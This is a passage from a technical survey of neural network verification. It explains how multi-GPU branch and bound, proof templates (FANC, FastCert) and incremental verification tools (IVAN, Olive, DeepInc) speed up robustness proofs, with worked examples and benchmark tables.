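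For the digit classifier, sharding saves no memory when batch sizes are equal. One GPU with batches of 4,096 used 1,537 MB, and each of two GPUs with batches of 512 used 216 MB, but this sevenfold difference comes from the smaller batches.

To make the comparison fair, Vorobyov and Ilyushin added an option that makes the single-GPU version follow the sharded version's rules. With this option, both use a fixed batch size and process the same number of subproblems in each round. On the digit classifier, for example, both processed 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds at the larger batch size.

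Equal workloads are the right basis for comparing memory. A speed comparison would also need to test one GPU and two with the best settings for each, because the option switches off features that may help a single GPU finish sooner. Vorobyov and Ilyushin do not report running times. Sharding probably makes a verifier slower, since the GPUs have to exchange weights again for every layer of every pass. In the branch-and-bound tests, Vorobyov and Ilyushin also had to disable direct transfers between the two GPUs because of a hardware problem.

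All the experiments used two GPUs, and every network in the comparisons also fitted on one. Neither method has been tested on a network too large for a single GPU.

### Dividing the search tree among GPUs

When developers train a model with sharding, each GPU usually processes different training examples. In the verification runs, each GPU needed as much memory as one GPU working alone, so both evidently bounded the whole batch. If each GPU bounded half of the subproblems instead, it would need only about half of the α values, and the search could also finish sooner. Each GPU would still need access to all the weights, but that is rarely a problem for the networks in the competition.

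Other fields already run branch and bound on several GPUs. *An Adaptative Multi-GPU based Branch-and-Bound* (2012) applies it to flow-shop scheduling, the problem of finding the best order to send jobs through a series of machines. The program divides a pool of subproblems among the GPUs, gives each GPU its own CPU thread and merges the results when all have finished. A neural network verifier could divide its subproblems in the same way.

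Some verifiers for few-pixel robustness already use several GPUs. Such verifiers check whether a classifier keeps its label when an attacker changes a small number of pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a verifier has to prove robustness for many sets at once. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) does this by verifying larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every set lies inside at least one. Its verifier, CoVerD, ran on a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and proved robustness to six changed pixels for some images within 42 minutes.

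The verifier *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) runs four GPU workers on a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. It can also use subproblems that restrict only some of the changed pixels. For example, one subproblem might cover every case in which a particular pixel changes, wherever the other four changed pixels are. If the bound is good enough, this settles every set that contains that pixel; otherwise, the verifier fixes a second pixel. Before the search, FocusBranch tests a sample of subproblems to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

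With five changed pixels and a 30-minute limit, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 queries, and an improved version of CoVerD proved 375. This comparison does not show the effect of using four GPUs, because the algorithms also differ. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always chose the same kind of subproblem as the improved CoVerD, but it proved 274 queries compared with 196. Deng and colleagues attribute this gain to batching, because the older verifier cannot bound subproblems in batches. Batching would also help on a single GPU.

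Measurements comparing a neural network verifier's speed on one GPU and on several are hard to find. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention that others have studied dividing the search tree among GPUs, but give no figures and leave the approach to future work. The annual competition does not provide such measurements either, because each GPU machine that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 has only one GPU.

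The speedup from using more GPUs could depend heavily on the size of the search tree. Suppose one GPU can bound 4,096 subproblems per round and four can bound 16,384. Suppose also that every round takes equally long and that the number of open subproblems doubles each round until the GPUs are full. A search with 50,000 subproblems then takes 24 rounds on one GPU and 17 on four, a speedup of only 1.4, because the four GPUs are not yet full for most of their rounds. A search with 10 million subproblems takes 2,453 rounds on one GPU and 624 on four, a speedup of 3.9.

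These figures exclude the time for exchanging subproblems between GPUs, and they apply only if no GPU runs out of work while the others are busy. Even so, they suggest that several GPUs would be most useful for searches with many subproblems. The quadrotor query in the previous section needed over a billion, so filling the batches would be a negligible part of the search. For queries that finish within a few dozen rounds, giving each GPU a different query would be more efficient.

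## FANC and FastCert: reusing intermediate proofs in incomplete verification

Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimates that a verifier may have to answer roughly 10,000 to 100,000 queries about a safety-critical network before it goes into use. Many of these queries are nearly identical. For example, if an attacker can change any 2 × 2 patch of a handwritten digit, the patch can be in 27 × 27 = 729 positions. Each position needs its own query, even though the image, label and network are the same.

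A template is a set of values at an intermediate layer for which a verifier has already proved that the rest of the network behaves as required, so the verifier does that part of the work only once. The methods in this section use templates in incomplete verifiers, while complete verifiers such as IVAN and Olive reuse search trees.

### How a template works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The verifier proves one query and records the range of every neuron at some layer k.
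2. It widens these ranges for as long as it can still prove the property for the remaining layers, and stores the result as a template.
3. For a later query, it computes the ranges only up to layer k.
4. If every range lies inside the template's range for the same neuron, the property holds and the verifier stops.
5. If any range falls outside, the verifier continues to the output as usual.

For example, the hidden neurons of the small network from the first section receive y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, the output is f = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), and the property is f ≤ 2.5. Suppose the first query allows x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Both y1 and y2 then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so f is at most 1.4. The verifier can enlarge the input box around the same centre until the proof only just succeeds, which happens when each input may move by 0.375 from the centre. Both y1 and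 y2 then lie between −0.25 and 1.25, which gives f ≤ 2.5, and these two ranges become the template.

A later query fixes x2 at 0 and lets x1 range from 0 to 1. Both y1 and y2 then lie between 0 and 1, which is inside the template, so the verifier proves the property without computing f. Comparing the two input regions would not have been enough, because the box that produced the template only covers x1 from 0.125 to 0.875.

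If x1 ranges from −1 to 0 instead, so do y1 and y2, and the template does not cover these ranges. This does not determine whether the property holds, so the verifier finishes the calculation and finds f ≤ 0.

A template saves almost no work in a network this small, but with seven layers, a match at layer 2 lets the verifier skip the remaining five. The comparison is fast because a template is a box, so the verifier only has to check two limits per neuron.

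### Many queries about one network

In 2022, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues published shared certificates, a method that uses templates for queries about a single network. An earlier version, *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), explains that the verifier can create templates while it works through the queries for an image or prepare them in advance from a dataset. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), templates prepared in advance can speed up queries about boxes that the verifier has not processed before.

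Shared certificates made verification 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, the method can place templates only after the last convolutional layer, so the verifier has already done most of the work before it can match a query to a template.

### FANC: templates for a changed network

Developers often compress a trained network before releasing it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes the smallest weights. Either one produces a new network, and proofs about the original do not apply to it. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that transfers templates from the original network to its compressed versions.

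To remain sound, FANC has to run each template through the remaining layers of the new network and discard the template if the proof fails. It also has to compute the ranges for every query with the new network's own early layers, since the old ranges may be wrong.

Suppose compression changes the small network's output to 1.1·ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). The template now allows an output of 1.1 × 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.625, so FANC has to discard it. If the output instead becomes ReLU(y1) + 0.9·ReLU(y2), the maximum is 2.375 and the template is still valid. Changes to the weights of the hidden neurons cannot invalidate this template, but they can move a query's ranges outside it.

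FANC adjusts each template before rechecking it, to make matches more likely. It runs the original image through the early layers of the new network, which takes very little time, and draws a small box around the resulting values. It then enlarges the template just enough to contain this box. The total speedup was 1.5 with this step and 1.26 without it. The adjustment is a heuristic, but it cannot cause a false proof because FANC rechecks the template afterwards.

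FANC can also create several templates per image. For one digit classifier, it divides the 28 × 28 image into 16 squares and finds how far all the pixels in each square can change before the proof fails. If compression invalidates some of the 16 templates, the others may still work.

Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with DeepZ, the incomplete verifier on which they built it. DeepZ propagates bounds forwards and, unlike interval arithmetic, tracks some of the links between neurons. On quantized networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median of 1.55, excluding the time to create the templates. In the best case, which involved brightness changes, verification took 9.2 seconds per image instead of 38.1, but creating the templates took another 11.2 seconds. When all the time spent verifying both the original network and one quantized version was included, the speedup in this case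 was 2.27. Across all networks and attacks, this combined speedup ranged from 0.99 to 2.35.

Pruning shows how far a network can change before the templates stop working. Ugare and colleagues measure the change by comparing the two networks' values at every layer:

c = largest value of ‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ / ‖N(x)‖ over all layers and a set of test images

N(x) and N′(x) are the values at one layer of the original and changed networks. The table gives average times per image, again excluding template creation, for a fully connected digit classifier and 2 × 2 patches.

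| Weights removed | Difference c | DeepZ (s) | FANC (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 31.7 | 11.3 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 31.1 | 11.4 | 2.72 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 2.78 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 1.09 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 0.99 |

The speedup hardly changes up to 60% and then disappears almost immediately. Because c is quick to compute, a developer can use it to predict whether templates are worth trying, but the threshold differs between networks. A convolutional digit classifier with the same difference of 0.16 still had a speedup of 1.48.

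Most of the gain comes from the templates themselves rather than from transferring them. The row for 0% shows that templates speed up verification of the unchanged network just as much, because its 729 queries per image are similar. Transferring templates saves the time needed to create new ones. With 10% of the weights removed, verification takes 31.1 seconds from scratch, about 22.6 seconds with newly created templates and 11.4 seconds with transferred ones. For all ten versions of this network together, including the time spent creating the original templates, FANC was 1.73 times as fast as DeepZ. On three other networks, it was between 1.36 and 1.46 times as fast.

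Templates do not help with the most common robustness property, in which every pixel may change by up to ε, because it needs only one query per image. Creating a template typically takes five to ten attempts, each about as much work as a query. Ugare and colleagues therefore tested attacks that require many queries per image, such as patches, changes to three pixels, rotation and brightness.

### A formula for the speedup

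All four of FANC's test networks came from the same robust training procedure, so the results leave open how well templates work on other networks. Kanak Das studied this question together with all three developers of FANC and others. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, begin with a formula for the speedup S from placing templates at one layer:

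S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the number of layers and k is the layer with the templates.
- r is the number of queries for the image and m is the number of templates.
- ν is the time to process one layer, which the formula assumes to be the same for all layers.
- λ is the time to create one template, measured in complete verification runs.
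- η is the time to compare a query with one template.
- ρ is the match rate, the share of queries that fall inside at least one template.

The formula compares the time per query with and without templates. Without them, a query takes Lν. With them, every query still goes through the first k layers, but only a fraction 1 − ρ of queries go through the rest, so the layers take Lν − ρ(L − k)ν on average. Comparing a query with the templates adds ηm, and each query's share of the time spent creating them adds λmLν/r. Dividing the sum by Lν gives the expression in brackets.

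Take a network with seven layers, templates at layer 2 and overheads that total 0.08. If 60% of the queries match, the speedup is

1 / (1 + 0.08 − 0.6 × 5/7) ≈ 1.54

If no query matches, the speedup is 1 / 1.08 ≈ 0.93, so templates make verification slower. Templates break even at a match rate of 0.08 × 7/5, or about 11%.

Templates at a later layer usually match more queries, but each match saves less work. With the same overheads, templates at layer 5 would give a speedup of only 1.26 even if every query matched.

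### Why one template may not fit all queries

To cover a query, a template must contain the query's range for every neuron. If a neuron is unstable in the query, its range includes both negative and positive values, so the template's range does too, and the neuron is also unstable in the template. A template that covers many queries therefore includes the unstable neurons of all of them.

Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 20 queries leaves ten of them unstable. If the same ten are unstable in every query, one template with ten unstable neurons may cover all the queries. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, all 200 neurons are unstable in a template that covers every query. Each unstable neuron adds an approximation error, and the errors grow from layer to layer, so the verifier probably can't prove the property for this template. Using one template per query would avoid this,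 but creating 20 templates would take more time than they save.

Das and colleagues measure this effect with what they call jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a percentage p of the queries. If the same ten neurons are unstable in every query, the share is 95% for every p above zero. If each query has a different ten, every neuron is stable in 19 of the 20 queries, so the share is 100% up to p = 95% and drops to zero at p = 100%. A steep drop like this is a sign that a single template will not cover all the queries.

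They tested the idea on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six different ways on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For 100 images per network, they created one template per layer and counted how many queries, each changing up to 30 random pixels, matched. In the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually dropped quickly and very few queries matched. Both measures were generally higher in later layers, where different changes to the same image lead to more similar values.

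But a high share of jointly stable neurons does not guarantee matches. In two of the CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons in the early layers were jointly stable, but hardly any queries matched. A neuron can be active in every query and still take values between 1 and 2 in one query and between 5 and 6 in another, so a template built around the lower range does not cover the higher one.

### How training changes the match rate

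Of the two networks with this problem, one came from ordinary training and the other from PGD training, which searches for the most harmful change to each training image and trains the network to resist it. PGD training makes a network more robust in practice but computes no guarantees. The other four methods are forms of certified training, which relies at least partly on guaranteed bounds to make the network easier to verify.

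Certified training generally led to more matches. Das and colleagues explain that such networks have to learn features that remain informative when the input changes, so different queries about the same image produce similar ranges at the intermediate layers.

Even among networks with certified training, the match rate is hard to predict. At layer 2 of the digit classifiers, it was about 80% for networks trained with TAPS but less than 60% for those trained with CPD, which is designed to protect against patches. All of FANC's test networks were trained with CPD, so FANC's results might have been better or worse with another certified training method.

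### FastCert: testing the templates first

Earlier tools used templates at fixed layers that their developers had chosen by hand. FastCert, the tool built by Das and colleagues, makes the choice separately for each image. It tries one, two and four templates at every layer where a speedup is possible, and counts how many of 200 sample queries match. It then compares the match rate with the break-even rate from the formula:

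minimum ρ = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) × L / (L − k)

FastCert keeps the layers that pass this test, each with the best number of templates, and can use several layers at once. If no layer passes, it verifies the image without templates. The estimated match rates varied considerably with fewer than about 150 sample queries but became stable at around 200. This sample is small compared with the 75,000 queries FastCert then had to verify for each image.

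These queries came from CoVerD, the few-pixel verifier from the previous section, and its predecessor Calzone. The property concerned only three changed pixels, but the groups of pixels in the queries varied in size and sometimes contained 100 or more. Templates have to cover more varied ranges here than in FANC's tests, where each few-pixel query changed exactly three pixels.

With ten images, this came to 750,000 queries per network. The table shows some of the results for Calzone's queries and DeepZ. Fixed reuse means one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. The speedups are relative to DeepZ without templates.

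| Network | Matches, fixed reuse | Matches, FastCert | Speedup, fixed reuse | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CPD (large) | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, CPD (convolutional) | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD (large) | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

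On the PGD digit classifier, FastCert raised the match rate from almost zero to 89%, but the speedup was only 1.17x. The matches were probably in late layers, where there is little verification work left to skip.

Das and colleagues made 48 such comparisons, using both tools' queries and two verifiers, DeepZ and plain interval arithmetic. Fixed reuse ranged from 14% slower than using no templates to 1.91 times as fast. FastCert was faster than fixed reuse in 46 comparisons, equal in one and slightly slower in one. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as fixed reuse, which saved seven hours overall on queries that took about 70 hours without templates.

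Part of this advantage comes from avoiding slowdowns. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, FastCert was about 1.1 times as fast as fixed reuse but slightly slower than using no templates. Over the 48 comparisons, FastCert had an average speedup of 1.24 relative to using no templates, and fixed reuse had one of 1.09.

These savings apply only to incomplete verification, which is already fast. Without templates, the 750,000 queries for one network took between 48 minutes and two and a half hours, or 4 to 12 milliseconds each. Some queries remained unproved, including more than half of those for one digit classifier. Calzone and CoVerD would normally divide such queries into smaller groups of pixels and, if that failed, pass them to a complete verifier. Das and colleagues left the complete verifier out of their measurements. If it accounted for half of the total time, FastCert's best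 speedup of 2.10 would reduce the total by only about a quarter.

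## IVAN and Olive: restarting from the old search tree after the weights change

A developer who has verified a network may later quantize it, prune some of its weights, fine-tune it on new data or repair a fault. These updates usually keep the same neurons but change the weights, so the developer has to check the same properties again. FANC and FastCert help only incomplete verifiers, and a complete verifier normally repeats its whole branch-and-bound search.

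*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which starts the second search from the tree the first one produced. A slightly changed network behaves like the original on most inputs, so the splits that led to a proof before will probably do so again.

### Starting at the old leaves

The splits in a tree refer to neurons by position, for example "first neuron active", so they can be applied to any network with the same architecture, whatever its weights.

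For the small network from the first section, the old tree has five nodes. Suppose an update changes the output to

f = 1.1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the property is still f ≤ 2.5. The table compares the upper bounds on f before and after the update.

| Node | Phases fixed | Old bound | New bound | Outcome for the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | 3 | 3.2 | not proved |
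| A | first inactive | 2 | 2 | proved |
| B | first active | 3 | 3.2 | not proved |
| B1 | first active, second inactive | 2 | 2.2 | proved |
| B2 | both active | 2 | 2.2 | proved |

A fresh search computes all five new bounds. A verifier that starts from the old tree skips the root and B, where the bounds were too weak last time, and computes bounds only for the three leaves. These bounds of 2, 2.2 and 2.2 prove the property. If one of them had been too weak, the verifier would have split that leaf as usual.

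If a fresh search would build the same tree, skipping the inner nodes can save at most about half the work. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so the speedup is (2L − 1)/L, which is 1.67 for the small network and approaches 2 for large trees. To gain more, IVAN has to make the tree smaller.

### Scoring, removing and reordering splits

IVAN scores each split by how much it tightened the bound in the old search. Let LB(n) be the lower bound on the margin at node n, and let a split on neuron r produce two parts. Then

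improvement(n, r) = min(LB(part 1) − LB(n), LB(part 2) − LB(n))

The formula takes the smaller of the two gains because the verifier has to prove both parts. A neuron's observed score, H_obs(r), is its average improvement over all the nodes where the old search split on it.

In the small network, the margin is 2.5 minus the bound on f. It was −0.5 at the root and at B, and 0.5 at the three leaves. The split on the first neuron at the root therefore scores min(1, 0) = 0, and the split on the second neuron at B scores min(1, 1) = 1.

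When IVAN has to choose a new split, it combines this record with H(n, r), the estimate that the underlying verifier would normally use:

new score = α·H(n, r) + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in CROWN. The threshold θ separates useful from useless splits, so neurons whose observed score is above θ move up the ranking and the others move down. On one digit classifier, reordering alone worked best with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. It gave no speedup with θ = 0, which never penalises a useless split.

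IVAN also removes splits from the old tree whose improvement was no greater than θ. For each one, it keeps the subtree below the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, attaches it to the parent and discards the other subtree. It then starts verifying the new network from the leaves of this shorter tree.

In the small network, IVAN would remove the root split and keep what was below B, so the shorter tree splits only on the second neuron. With the new weights, the bound is 2.2 if that neuron is inactive, which is enough, but 3.1 if it is active, so IVAN must also split on the first neuron and compute two more bounds. The total is four bounds, one fewer than a fresh search needs but one more than reusing the complete old tree. The first neuron's score was misleading because the proof needs both splits, and whichever comes first appears not to help.

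In a four-neuron example from Ugare and colleagues, a fresh search needs nine bounds. Starting at the old tree's leaves reduces this to five, as does reordering the splits without reusing the tree. Starting from a shortened tree reduces it to three.

### Why the answer stays reliable after any update

IVAN uses the old bounds only to decide where to split. It bounds every leaf again with the new weights, so it never uses the old bounds as evidence about the new network.

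The leaves together also cover every allowed input, even after IVAN has removed part of the tree. When IVAN removes a split, the subtree it keeps no longer has that phase condition, so it applies to the parent's whole region. In the small network, the split on the second neuron originally covered only inputs that made the first neuron active, but after the removal it covered all inputs. The property therefore holds if IVAN proves every leaf.

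IVAN is also complete if the underlying verifier is, because it keeps splitting any leaf it cannot settle and there are only finitely many neurons to split. Neither argument depends on the size of the update, so a poor starting tree can slow verification but cannot cause a false proof.

For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also prove when the old leaves are certain to be enough:

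size of change ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. LB is the margin that the old tree proved, C is the vector that turns the network's outputs into a margin, and η is the greatest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer. In the small network, LB is 0.5, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is 2, so the limit is 0.25. The update changed one weight by 0.1, which is within the limit. The limit is exact here, because raising the first weight to 1.25 brings the largest output to 2.5, and any further increase violates the property.

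Quantization changes all the layers, so this guarantee does not cover it, and the benefit of the old tree is a matter for experiments.

### Speedups on quantized networks

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on local robustness, using two digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, each quantized to 16-bit and to 8-bit integers. Their baseline was a branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds with linear programming, using Gurobi on a 64-core processor. IVAN used the same bounding method, so the comparison isolates the effect of reusing the old tree.

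The table shows each version's speedup over the baseline, calculated from the total time for all queries that the baseline solved.

| Network | 16-bit: old leaves only | 16-bit: reordering only | 16-bit: full IVAN | 8-bit: old leaves only | 8-bit: reordering only | 8-bit: full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
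| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The full method was the fastest in nine of the ten cases. Reordering usually helped more than starting at the old leaves. The speedup of 2.51 from starting at the old leaves alone exceeds the limit of 2. This can happen because a fresh search on the new network does not always build the same tree.

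Ugare and colleagues give a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these classifiers. The table's ten totals for the full method have a geometric mean of about 2.2, so they must have averaged differently, probably over individual queries.

On ACAS Xu, IVAN's reported geometric mean speedup was 3.8 over the baseline, RefineZono, which splits the input region. Measured by total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast on the 16-bit networks and 3.1 times as fast on the 8-bit ones. The 16-bit networks needed trees of 285 nodes on average, so IVAN had a lot of earlier work to reuse.

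All these figures cover only the verification of the new network. Unlike FANC, which needs extra time to create templates, IVAN gets its tree as a by-product of the original verification and only has to store it.

IVAN's gains came from a small number of long queries. The baseline solved 660 queries about the image classifiers, and for 596 of them the old tree had at most five nodes, so reusing it could save almost no time. On the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, the 86 queries with such small trees took 19 seconds without IVAN and 18 seconds with it. The other 12 queries took 160 seconds without IVAN and 23 seconds with it.

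A single query accounted for over half of the time saved on that network. IVAN reduced the query's tree from 345 nodes to 28 and its running time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds, a speedup of 43. Without this query, the network's overall speedup would have been about 2.7 instead of 4.4. The evidence is even weaker for the first CIFAR-10 classifier, because for each quantized version the baseline solved only one query with a larger tree.

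IVAN solved every query that the baseline solved, plus 13 others. It solved some of those 13 close to the 100-second time limit, including two that took 91 and 96 seconds.

Commercial solvers such as Gurobi have a built-in feature called warm starting, which begins the search from a previous solution. Ugare and colleagues tried this with mixed integer programming and found no significant speedup. A previous solution gives the solver one good starting point, but a proof has to cover the entire region, and the solution provides little information about how to divide it.

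### How the gain falls as the update grows

8-bit quantization rounds the weights more coarsely than 16-bit quantization, and IVAN's speedup was lower with 8 bits on every network. To test larger updates, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a given percentage and verified 100 properties per network. The table gives the average speedups.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
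|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With weight changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh search on four of the five networks. Its speedup at 2% was largest on the convolutional digit classifier, but at 5% it took nearly twice as long as a fresh search on that network. The size of change at which IVAN becomes slower on one network therefore doesn't reliably predict where that will happen on another.

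IVAN can lose time because it never merges leaves during the new search. If the new network needs different splits, the verifier still has to bound all the old leaves, then add the useful splits below each one. Running a fresh search alongside IVAN and stopping both at the first answer would limit the loss, but it would need twice as many processors.

According to Ugare and colleagues, randomly changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does, since these often affect some layers much more than others. However, their experiments did not include fine-tuned or repaired networks. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction to change the network's behaviour, so it could affect the tree differently from random changes of the same size.

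### When the new network has a counterexample

IVAN solved 13 more queries than the baseline, and all 13 were proofs rather than counterexamples. In a proof, skipping any inner node saves work, but a search for a counterexample can end at any node, including one that IVAN skips.

The small network illustrates this if the first output weight rises to 1.3 instead of 1.1. The largest output is then 2.6, at x1 = x2 = 1, so the property no longer holds. A fresh search computes a bound of 3.6 at the root, reached at that same input. The verifier runs the network on the input, gets 2.6 and stops after computing one bound. With the complete old tree, IVAN's pseudocode bounds all three leaves before it checks the results, so it computes three bounds.

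Olive, presented by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, also starts at the old leaves, but examines the most suspicious ones first. It judges them by two features:

- **Depth.** A deep node has many fixed phases, so its bound involves less approximation, and an input that appears to violate the property is more likely to be a real counterexample.
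- **Lower bound on the margin.** A low bound suggests that the property came close to failing there in the old network.

These features can conflict, because bounds generally become tighter deeper in the tree. The greedy version of Olive always takes the deepest node and uses the bound only to break ties. In the small network, it starts with B1 or B2, both of which contain the counterexample, and finishes after computing one bound.

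In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the old tree has four leaves at the same depth, with margins of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Greedy Olive starts with the 0.5 leaf and immediately finds a counterexample there, whereas IVAN needs three bounds and a fresh search needs six.

The greedy version can get stuck if the update has moved the counterexample elsewhere, because it keeps splitting the same leaf until it has settled that whole part of the tree. A second version therefore balances suspicious leaves against neglected ones. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play. Each unresolved node receives a reward:

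reward = σ·(depth / K) + (1 − σ)·(p / p_min)

K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the lower bound on the margin at the node, and p_min is the lowest such bound in the old tree. Both bounds are negative, so the second term grows as the node's bound falls. σ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A proved node gets a reward of minus infinity, so Olive never returns to it. A real counterexample gets plus infinity, which ends the search.

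Olive then adds a bonus for nodes that it has rarely explored:

priority = reward + c·√(2·ln(total nodes explored) / nodes explored below this one)

A larger c makes Olive explore more widely. For a second update of the same example network, the greedy version needed six bounds and the balanced version needed four.

### The 1,445 queries used to test Olive

Zhang and colleagues started with five original networks and produced 15 changed ones. They pruned 7% or 12% of the weights of the two digit classifiers and also quantized them. For the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, they pruned 0.1%, 1% or 3% of the weights. They did not quantize these because they expected it to change the networks' behaviour too much.

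| Original network | ReLU neurons | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 241 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 675 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,582 | 173 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 149 |

For each image, Olive's benchmark uses a radius ε chosen so that the original verification produced a sizeable tree, in most cases with 100 to 500 nodes. In IVAN's tests, by contrast, about 90% of the solved queries had trees of at most five nodes. Olive's benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing methods that reuse trees, but it is a less reliable guide to the time a developer would save on an ordinary mix of queries.

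Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on queries with counterexamples. It was about as fast on proofs, as expected, because search order matters little for them.

Part of the advantage may come from the search order rather than from the old tree. The verifier Oliva uses a similar order without any earlier run. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reports that, over 690 queries, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Again, the gains were greatest for violated properties. These maximums do not show how Oliva would compare with Olive on a typical query, but they make a fresh search with a good order a useful baseline for any method that keeps the old tree.

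### Reusing old counterexamples and contradictions

If the original network already violated the property, the old counterexample is an even better starting point. *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (Tang, 2024) extends IVAN to use it. The tool, I-IVAN, first checks the subproblems in which the original network failed, and it reuses information from the old bound calculations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was up to 7.71 times as fast as IVAN.

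Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, take a similar approach with DeepInc, which they built on Marabou. If the old search found a counterexample, DeepInc begins with the leaf that contained it. It then checks leaves that the old search never reached, starting with those whose phase conditions differ least from the first leaf's. It checks the leaves without counterexamples last.

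For a leaf without a counterexample, DeepInc can also reuse the reason for the old result. Marabou rules out a leaf when the limits on the variables in some linear equation contradict each other. DeepInc can rebuild the same equation with the new weights, tighten the limits with linear programming and check whether the contradiction remains. If it doesn't, DeepInc runs the ordinary solver on that leaf. Rebuilding the old equation seldom helped, so the version that Yang and colleagues tested skips this step and relies on the tree and the tighter limits.

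They tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks with random weight changes of up to 5%. It was faster than Marabou on 81% of the queries, and Marabou took twice as long in total. DeepInc was about 1.6 times as fast as Marabou where the property held and about 42 times as fast where it was violated.

The second figure depends on the old counterexample. In every test, the verification result was the same for the changed network as for the original, so each violated query had been violated before. The new counterexample was in the same leaf as the old one in over 90% of the violated queries where DeepInc was faster, and in a different leaf in all of those where it was slower. The tests do not show how DeepInc performs when an update breaks a property that used to hold, which is the case a developer would most want to detect.

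DeepInc's proofs were less sensitive to the size of the update than IVAN's. DeepInc could rule out 89% of leaves without a new search when the weights changed by 0.1%, and 86% when they changed by 5%. It was tested on ACAS Xu networks, which are much smaller than most of the image classifiers used to test IVAN, so the difference may be due as much to the networks as to the methods.

Yang and colleagues also used DeepInc to check whether repairs had worked on five ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. They limited how far each weight could move during the repair. Very tight limits made the violation difficult to fix, but looser limits allowed a repair that preserved more of the networks' other properties, especially local robustness, than existing repair methods did.

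### Rules about neuron phases

A verifier can also find facts at one leaf that are useful beyond that leaf. *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, from POSTECH in South Korea, describes a plan to store such facts, called activation properties, in a database. Each is a rule about neuron phases, for example that if one neuron is active and another inactive, a third cannot be active. The verifier would extract these rules from subproblems without counterexamples, make them as general as possible, and use them in later searches to discard subproblems before bounding them. As of October 2025, the work was ongoing and had no published measurements.

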